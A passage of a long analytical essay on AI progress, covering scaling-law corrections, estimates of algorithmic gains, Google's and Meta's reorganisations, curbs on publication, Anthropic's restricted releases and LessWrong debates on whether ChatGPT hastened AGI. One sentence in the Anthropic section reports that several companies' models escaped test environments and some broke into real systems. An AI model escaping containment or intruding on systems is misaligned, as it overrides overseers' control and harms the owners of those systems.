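No model can remove the 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. For GPT-3, the second term is about 0.06 and the third is 0.25. By this estimate, four-fifths of the error that GPT-3 could in principle have avoided came from too little training text.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in the MIT study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite later work that traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. They estimate that the correction reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, within the range of two to four that Ho and colleagues had calculated. The correction required no new chip or kind of network. It also reduced the compute needed to run models, since Chinchilla has 40 percent as many parameters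 as GPT-3.

The old advice may also have slowed the adoption of mixture of experts. The study that predicted experts would stop helping trained all its models on 130 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Chinchilla used. Fedus and colleagues noted in their 2022 review that the prediction depended on this token count and might need to be re-examined.

### How much the techniques were worth

Researchers measure a technique's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. A technique that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

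Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from all improvements together. They collected the scores of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula that treats each passing year as equivalent to an increase in model size and training text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That rate gives a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023.

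No comparison in their data shows even half that gain, and they advise caution about the figure. They also could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. They estimated a gain of about 7 from the transformer alone, with a range from 3 to 46, so even with the Chinchilla correction, the best-known advances explained only a small part of the 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by training small transformers, removing modern components one at a time and measuring the loss in efficiency. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. With every improvement they tested, including the transformer itself, a small modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

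They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. In each case the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as a power of the training compute C:

loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage grows with the budget. The table gives a rough calculation of this advantage from the two fitted curves.

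| Compute used to train the LSTM | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 7 |
| 10^18 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 340 |

At typical 2017 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77-fold. At 2023 budgets, they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else they included for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, which attribute 88 percent of the total to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together.

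These results extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many as the largest of them. Only the first row of the table is within the range tested for LSTMs, and even the figure of 77 is well outside it. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also had little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs to draw on, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain in every variant they tried, so the 88 percent share is more believable than the total of 3,360.

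Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the earlier estimate, revisited it in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude but accepts that his own figure is probably due in part to gains that grow with scale. He also accepts a criticism that his method could have overstated the yearly rate by up to nine times because it treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time.

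Better training text probably explains another part. The researcher Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but admitted that he offered little detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with every combination of seven published model designs and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. On fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest design gave a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models.

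Neither experiment covers the training that produced reasoning models. Ho's best guess for all training is a tenfold gain per year, with a range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain per year for 2023 to 2025, by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Models that learn from a stronger model's answers can raise such an estimate, so it partly measures how little compute others need to catch up.

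### Why a valuable technique can look unimportant

Companies usually test a new idea on small models first because they cannot afford to try every idea on a large one. This works well for techniques that help equally at every size, but it can be misleading for those that help more as models grow. Suppose a new design has a gain of 0.8 at 10^18 operations, meaning it does worse than the old one, and suppose the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 operations the gain would be 12.8, but a test at that size takes 10,000 times as much compute. A manager who sees only the first test will cancel the project.

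In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several published techniques on two sizes of a small language model. The techniques they expected to help at every size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The ones they expected to need a lot of compute made the smaller model worse and came out about even on the larger one. They did not test bigger models, so the results do not show the large gains expected from these techniques at greater scale.

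Sanderson and colleagues classify both the transformer and mixture of experts as techniques that need scale. The evidence on mixture of experts conflicts, because Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of about 2 at any scale. Its need for memory and fast connections still makes it much more practical for a company with a large data centre.

A research team could test a technique at several small sizes and check whether the gain grows. But the trend is hard to read from small runs, as the wide range in Gundlach's total shows, and some techniques work less well as models grow. The largest of the 2017 mixture models, with 137 billion parameters, did worse on new text than smaller versions. Funding every disappointing idea in the hope that it improves with size would also be a poor policy.

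Inventing a technique usually takes much less compute than proving its value. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half needed no more than training GPT-2 did, and nine needed almost none because they only rearranged the same calculations. The experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3, which showed what the design could do with much more compute, took nearly 8,000 times as many.

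Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested an idea on larger models, so they understate the resources needed to turn these ideas into dependable methods. A large company has an advantage in that later work, if it chooses to use it. Google had enough computing power to find out early how far its techniques would scale, while a university group usually had to stop at the small test.

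A small test can also miss a technique's main benefit. Patel and Han argue that most improvements in model design did less to save compute than to make large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. Small models don't have these problems, so a technique that solves them will seem to do nothing until someone attempts a run large enough to fail without it.

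## Reorganised laboratories and restricted models, 2023 to 2026

When ChatGPT came out, Google still divided its AI researchers and chips between two laboratories. Over the next four years it merged the laboratories, paid to bring back an engineer whose chatbot it had refused to release, and put model development directly under its chief executive. It also became more cautious about publishing research. By 2026 Anthropic was holding back models too, though for different reasons than Google had given.

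### Google's response to ChatGPT

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing. Google's own advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

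LaMDA's fact look-up was meant to catch this kind of claim. The executives had been right to fear embarrassment, but the damage didn't last. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March, and by May Google's shares were above their earlier price.

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Researchers at Google Brain had worked on the transformer and LaMDA, while DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had produced the Chinchilla correction. Hassabis later explained that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Brin had admitted that Google underinvested in scaling up, and by Hassabis's account it had also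 divided its investment between the two laboratories.

Two papers from spring 2022 suggest that the split between DeepMind and Google's other researchers may have made PaLM less efficient. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result at the end of March. About a week later, other Google researchers described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same training compute would have produced a model with about 145 billion parameters, trained on 2.9 trillion tokens, which would have needed roughly a quarter as much compute to generate each answer. A single laboratory might have made the same mistake, because PaLM's training must have begun before DeepMind's paper appeared, but it would have had a better chance of hearing about the result in time.

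The merged laboratory announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, and Google renamed Bard after them two months later.

Shazeer returned in August 2024, nearly three years after he had left because Google would not release his chatbot. Google brought him back through an agreement with his company, worth $2.7 billion according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). The money also paid for a licence to the company's technology, and several other researchers came with him. He became a technical co-lead of Gemini (Neowin, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, 2026). In June 2026, he left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structures, left for Anthropic the same week. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributes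 to the two departures.

### Who controls the chips and the launch dates

Before 2023, Google's laboratories could start their own large models but needed other executives to launch them. The merger put the company's main models and the chips for training them under one leader. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up daily management and became chairman of Google DeepMind. The laboratory's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over its operations. Kavukcuoglu works in California and reports to Pichai.

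Brin is also closely involved, although he has no formal executive post. He tests models and discusses technical plans, according to 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. In April he had urged hundreds of employees to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Reuters (*Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle*, 2026). DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to California and that the laboratory was losing some independence. Google disputed this, saying the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

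Google brought a disruptive technology into its main business, the reverse of what Christensen advised incumbents to do, and for a while this seemed to work. Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in November 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. In February 2026 Hassabis spoke of a return to the "shipping culture" of ten or fifteen years earlier and said that someone else would disrupt Google if it did not disrupt itself.

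Google then fell behind again. In May 2026 it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month, but the model was still in testing in early August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to prioritise coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors worked on coding and on agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Coding agents later became the basis for products for ordinary office workers.

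This anonymous account comes from people unhappy with their employer, but it resembles what Christensen and Bower found among disk-drive makers, where existing customers decided which projects got attention. Closer control by the parent company may speed up a launch but still leave the laboratory working on the wrong projects.

Google also became less cautious about what it launched. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised, and that it did not publish the longer version of the report until late June, months after the full model.

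In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's strongest released model behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google has since released Gemini 4, but on 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google was third at best.

The firm's co-founder, Micah Hill-Smith, thinks Google could still do very well without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. Teece's framework leads to the same prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer other assets to rely on if their models are no longer the best.

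### Meta's slower merger of research and products

Meta is a useful comparison with Google because it had no search engine to protect. It founded a research laboratory under LeCun in 2013 and let its researchers publish freely. As at Google, the laboratory was good at research and had no direct responsibility for products.

In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers, and within days its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a product group for generative AI. Meta now had separate research and product teams working on closely related models. In June 2025, about two years after Google merged its AI laboratories, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation that combined the two teams.

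A chatbot posed little threat to Meta's advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so the replacement effect cannot explain much of this delay. It seems more likely that Meta was slow because its laboratory measured itself by papers and the company was unsure which product the research was for. Meta's delay weakens the case that search advertising alone explains Google's, since Meta had little reason to protect its advertising from chatbots.

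### The retreat from publication

Google changed its publication rules within three months of ChatGPT's release. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told his researchers in February that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products.

The Financial Times described further limits in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer paper today.

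Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back results that showed Google's models performing worse and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding these results had little to do with protecting inventions. An embargo on a new method delays outsiders, but suppressing unfavourable comparisons also makes the remaining papers too favourable to the company's models.

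These limits fit Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's finding that manufacturers published less after close competitors used their research. Competitors' use of Google's transformer is one of the clearest examples of such use. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anyone pays for them, according to a Science article reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*.

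The same article describes a study of 317 AI start-ups that had each been valued at more than $1 billion. More than half had never had an employee as first or last author of a scientific paper, and the start-ups together accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many of these companies describe their models. It therefore shows how little they publish in academic papers, but is weaker evidence of how much they keep secret.

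### What happens when researchers move to large firms

Publication also falls when researchers switch employers, even if no company changes its rules. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new PhDs working in universities three years after graduation fell from about 61 to 47 percent. The share at six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 percent.

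Good researchers publish more and also get more job offers, so it is hard to tell whether papers themselves attract employers. The study therefore used a leading AI conference that makes its rejected submissions and referees' scores public. Among papers with similar scores, acceptance is partly luck. From 18,000 first-time submitters, the study compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

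Miserocchi and colleagues then compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track university posts, before and after the move.

| Type of paper | Change after five years at a top firm, relative to university posts |
|---|---|
| All computer science | −57% |
| AI | −46% |
| Other computer science | −65% |

Multiplying these declines by the number of people who moved gives about 1,050 missing AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. People hoping for a job at a large firm may publish more than usual before they move, which would exaggerate the later drop. If the people who moved would have increased their output each year at a university, the estimate is too low.

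The conference experiment does not support this estimate, because it tests who gets hired, not what they publish afterwards. The estimate also provides little evidence about the effect of the 2023 limits, since the data end that year, most of the AI papers predate large language models, and the six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The figure is best read as the effect of ordinary corporate employment when large firms still published freely, so the loss today could well be larger.

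Researchers can publish fewer papers without their work becoming less important. Those who moved to the six firms produced more highly cited AI papers than before, but fewer highly cited papers in other areas. A second study, *Attention and money is all you need*, covered 42,000 AI researchers and found that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. It also puts the pay gap for the highest earners at $1.5 million a year.

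### Could OpenAI obtain the transformer today?

To build on the transformer in 2017, OpenAI needed only the published paper and code, a few GPUs, and researchers who could understand the work. A six-month embargo would have moved the paper's publication from June to December 2017. By itself, that would have delayed GPT, which appeared in June 2018, by about six months at most.

Never publishing would have mattered more, but probably would not have kept the design secret for many years. Arrow observed that employees take information with them when they leave, and this applies strongly to AI, where an experienced engineer may remember the few choices that make a method work. All eight of the transformer's inventors eventually left Google. When Shazeer joined OpenAI in 2026, he had led Gemini for nearly two years. He could not lawfully take Google's documents, but he would still remember which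 approaches had failed.

Competitors can also learn from products, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests. Chinese companies have continued to publish detailed reports and model weights. A newcomer in 2026 can learn much from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's releases that it could not learn from Google or OpenAI.

The remaining ways to acquire a new method favour wealthy organisations. Anyone could download the 2017 paper, but hiring people who know an unpublished method now means competing with multimillion-dollar salaries. University groups and companies as small as OpenAI was in 2017 would be shut out first.

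Google itself might lose in the long run by publishing less. Its translation system relied on attention, which researchers in Montreal had published. Shvadron found that follow-on research from universities tends to benefit the firm that did the original work, but outsiders can't improve on work that a firm doesn't publish.

### Models held back because of what they can do

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

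The stated danger was at least partly real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. A restricted launch also needs far fewer chips than a public one, so outsiders cannot rule out cost as another reason for the restriction.

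Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced broader restrictions on 30 November. Some reports merged them into a single delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But Amodei's essay, quoted in CyberScoop and in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes separate decisions about different stages:

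| Stage | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest part of training | Start the next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment |
| Internal use | Limit staff use of one frontier model for a time | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
| General release | Pause for new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough |

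Misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block requests and answers with dangerous content, such as help with a cyberattack. Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

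Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, though it followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and in some cases broke into real systems.

### How long models wait before release

Internal use matters more than it did in LaMDA's day, because companies now use their own models to write code and do research. A company that keeps a better model to itself for three months can use that model to build the next one. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month delay in release could be as long as the leader's entire advantage.

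Companies seldom publish the date their staff began using a model, but some related dates are public. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives August 2022 as the end of GPT-4's training.

| Model | Earlier date | Wider release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Announced February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| LaMDA | Shown on stage May 2021 | As Bard, March 2023 | 22 months |
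| First Claude | Trained spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year |
| GPT-4 | Finished training August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos class | Selected organisations, April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |

None of these gaps measures internal use directly. GPT-4 needed further training after August 2022 before it was fit for users, so part of its seven months was ordinary development. The two months for the Mythos class leave out any time Anthropic's staff had the model before April. The table therefore cannot show that the gaps have shortened, although competition has given companies a strong reason to shorten them.

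### Anthropic's reasons and Google's

Google was mostly worried about LaMDA's failures, such as false or offensive answers, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do well. This difference affects how long a developer delays a model's release. Better training tends to reduce false and offensive answers, but it also makes a model more useful to hackers, so the developer needs safeguards that improve at least as fast as the model.

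Google refused to let academics study Meena, whereas Anthropic let outside organisations use Mythos Preview and has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic has also accepted limits on its own staff's use of a model. Such limits would not protect its public image if it kept them secret. Concern about safety is therefore a more convincing explanation in Anthropic's case than in Google's.

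But Anthropic may benefit from being seen to hold back. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose about 7 percent after it announced the delay. Investors may have thought that a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks, or that a six-week delay would do very little harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and push competitors to copy them.

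One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its chips to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a false claim. Both replies have some force, but neither establishes that the chips would otherwise have been pretraining a new model in November. The evaluators inside the company could help settle this if Anthropic let them see and report how it had planned to use its chips. Even a real delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

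Other critics object to who makes the decision. After Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared in September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He argued against trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei would partly agree, since he wants laws that block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds without matching safety measures.

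In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic's attempt to raise the industry's standards by leading it also makes competitors hurry. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. In 2022, when Anthropic was small and little known, it kept Claude to itself for this reason. By 2026 competitors were trying to match its models, so a few weeks' delay could do much less to avoid a race.

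## How much the delays changed the pace of AI

Google and Anthropic both held back working chatbots, and useful techniques sometimes waited years for adoption. A company can keep a chatbot from the public for two years and hardly slow research, so these delays don't necessarily mean that AI would be years further on without them. There are three separate questions, with different answers: when the public could have had a chatbot, when a given capability could have existed, and whether later progress would have come sooner.

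The public's wait is the easiest to estimate. Google described Meena 34 months before ChatGPT came out and showed LaMDA on stage 18 months before. Neither date was a realistic launch date, because Meena was good mainly at small talk and Google published no safety results for LaMDA until January 2022. InstructGPT became OpenAI's standard model that month, so OpenAI had most of what it needed for ChatGPT by then. A company willing to accept mistakes like ChatGPT's could probably have launched a similar chatbot about a year earlier than OpenAI did, and a weaker one perhaps a year before that.

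### Could Google have had GPT-4 in 2019?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a much stronger claim, that Google could have had a GPT-4-level model in 2019. Google had the transformer and its own chips by then, so simple arithmetic can test part of his claim.

Google's largest TPU system in 2019 was a pod of about 1,000 linked chips, with a peak speed of around 10^17 operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they do useful work 30 percent of the time:

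training time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (10^17 × 0.3)

The table applies this to four models. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published its own. The PaLM and DeepSeek-V3 figures come from the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Operations | Time on one 2019 pod | Pods for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 4 months | 1.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 years | 11 |
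| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 21 years | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 years | 14 |

Google trained Meena on a whole pod for 30 days, which allows a check on the assumption that a pod runs at 30 percent of 10^17 operations per second. Meena's pod ran at about 60 percent by the rule of thumb, or about 40 percent by Epoch AI's lower estimate of Meena's training compute. The assumption therefore seems a little low, although a much larger model is harder to spread efficiently over many chips. Even at 60 percent, GPT-4 would have needed 43 pods.

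Google could clearly have trained GPT-3, which would have taken two to four months on the pod that trained Meena. It is less clear that Google could have trained GPT-4, which would have needed 86 such pods, or about 88,000 chips. Google has not said how many chips it had. OpenAI planned GPT-3 around a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which was extraordinary at the time. Google's PaLM came three years after Andreessen's date and still used only about an eighth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

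A team in 2019 would also have needed more compute than OpenAI did to reach the same quality. The figure of 86 pods already accounts for the transformer, which the team would have had, but the Chinchilla correction was still three years away. Without it, the team would have needed about 320 pods, based on the 3.7-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Ho and colleagues estimated faster progress, with the compute needed halving every eight months, which would raise the number to roughly 1,900. That rate may be too high, but even 320 pods would have been a huge commitment. With the methods of 2024, about 14 pods would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V3, which is a better model than the original GPT-4.

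Google would have needed more text as well. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-4's compute would train a model with about 400 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The collection Google assembled for LaMDA, which it described in 2022, held 1.56 trillion words. Google indexes the web and could probably have gathered more, but it would have had to clean and filter the text. It would also have needed to adapt RLHF to a large language model, which OpenAI did only later.

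Above all, nobody knew that such a run would work. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, many of its researchers doubted the plan for GPT-3, at a time when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. Hao also reports that Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power for one giant model after GPT-3 appeared, and that Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. This account must be incomplete, because Google had trained PaLM by spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But if Dean could not fully persuade Google with GPT-3 as evidence, he would have had little chance in 2019 of getting approval for a run more than 60 times as large.

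This doubt is easy to forget now. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, the essayist Gwern Branwen mocks how quickly researchers went from surprise at GPT-3 to treating better results from larger models as "boringly obvious".

Andreessen's claim therefore fails for GPT-4 unless Google also knew in 2019 what researchers learned over the next few years. But Google could have trained a model as large as GPT-3 in 2019, up to a year before OpenAI published GPT-3, if its managers had wanted to.

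### Did ChatGPT speed up AI?

If delaying a chatbot's release slows AI progress, releasing one should speed it up. People began arguing about this within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, particularly on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI risks. Most of their estimates concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

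In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research.

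Habryka guessed that $200 billion to $500 billion went into AI altogether in 2023, so the extra $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of that total. Christiano thought an increase of this size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he guessed not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought a dollar spent directly on AGI research mattered several times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense.

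A simple formula helps to compare the two guesses. Suppose that the compute available for the largest models grows fourfold each year. If a lasting increase in spending multiplies that compute by *m*, every later level arrives sooner by:

years gained = log(m) ÷ log(4)

A 5 percent increase in compute gains about 13 days, which is close to Christiano's one to two weeks. Doubling the compute gains six months. Christiano's full range of one to four weeks implies a lasting increase of 3 to 11 percent, and Habryka's range implies 24 to 53 percent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which total the extra money should be compared with. Ten billion dollars is small compared with all spending on AI, but it was large compared with what companies were spending on language models in 2022.

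Habryka's percentages seem more realistic on that narrower measure, because ChatGPT changed what several of the richest companies wanted to build. But the formula assumes that the extra spending would never have happened otherwise. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 three and a half months later. If GPT-4 would have caused much the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by only a few months.

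They also disagreed about whether RLHF deserved the credit. Christiano thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He believed it had been trained without RLHF, and thought its behaviour made it commercially unviable. Other commenters credited ChatGPT's free and convenient chat page. The disagreement matters more for judging Christiano's research than for judging the release, which included all of these things.

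Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a similar debate with a critic on LessWrong later in 2023. The critic said that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The critic expected this effect to grow, since better AI attracts more money and talent and can help with research.

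Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring all later AI forward by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Google already had the money to work at nearly full speed, and their research would have continued if ChatGPT had stayed private longer. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. He also noted that a later launch would have drawn the attention of policymakers later, and they might slow AI down.

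Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic, so he had a reason to want the effect to be small. His argument still holds up well for ChatGPT, because GPT-4 came out so soon afterward. It would be weaker if OpenAI had kept its models private for years, since Google might then have continued to refuse to launch its own.

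Rivalry also had effects that a dollar figure doesn't measure. Google merged its laboratories and lowered its standards for a launch, which probably sped up its work on large models. Its new limits on publication should slow the field somewhat, though nobody in these exchanges tried to estimate by how much.

### Two models of what limits progress

Many of these guesses depend on an assumption about what limits AI progress. Suppose the limit is insights, and that getting from the chatbots of 2022 to some far more capable system takes four discoveries, made one after another, with two years of work each. The system then arrives in 2030. If a company makes the chatbot a year earlier, and researchers start on the next discovery at once, the later discoveries and the final system also come a year earlier.

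Now suppose that computing power limits progress. The advanced system needs 10^28 operations, and chips will not be cheap enough for anyone to afford that until 2030. Releasing a chatbot earlier doesn't change that date. People get weaker systems sooner and have longer to study them, so the same progress is spread over more years. On this view, an early release gives the world a useful warning and does little harm.

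The pace of AI depends on both methods and computing power, since a better method can replace some computing power and more computing power can make up for a worse method. The transformer's advantage over older networks also seems to grow with the computing power used in training, so its discovery would have mattered much less if chips had been slower.

The version based only on chip prices also leaves out investment. A company can afford a given training run sooner if chips become cheaper or if its investors give it more money. ChatGPT had little effect on chip prices in 2022, but it greatly increased how much companies were willing to spend on them. An early release can therefore make advanced AI arrive sooner even if computing power is the only limit.

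A LessWrong contributor who thought insight was the main limit on AI progress guessed that something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI hadn't decided to build GPT-3 and invest in RLHF. This guess covers OpenAI's whole programme, so it doesn't conflict with Christiano's estimate of a few weeks for a single release.

A three-year delay still looks long for the underlying capability, since Google had LaMDA by January 2022. A public product could have taken longer, because Google repeatedly refused to release one. But Meta and the start-up that Shazeer and De Freitas founded also released chatbots in 2022, so a delay of one or two years seems more likely than seven.

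Other LessWrong writers questioned whether losing those years would have mattered for safety. Much early safety research assumed that advanced AI would resemble an ordinary computer program, and language models made some of that work less relevant. If useful research could begin only once language models existed, their earlier arrival also let that research start earlier. The time left to prepare would shrink only if advanced AI was sped up by more years than language models were.

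### Does holding back store up a sudden jump?

Some people argue that delay makes AI more dangerous because it creates an overhang, a stock of unused capability or computing power that allows a sudden advance once someone uses it. Christiano made a version of this argument for RLHF. He wrote that avoiding the method at best "introduces an important overhang", because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt when they discovered their mistake. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush.

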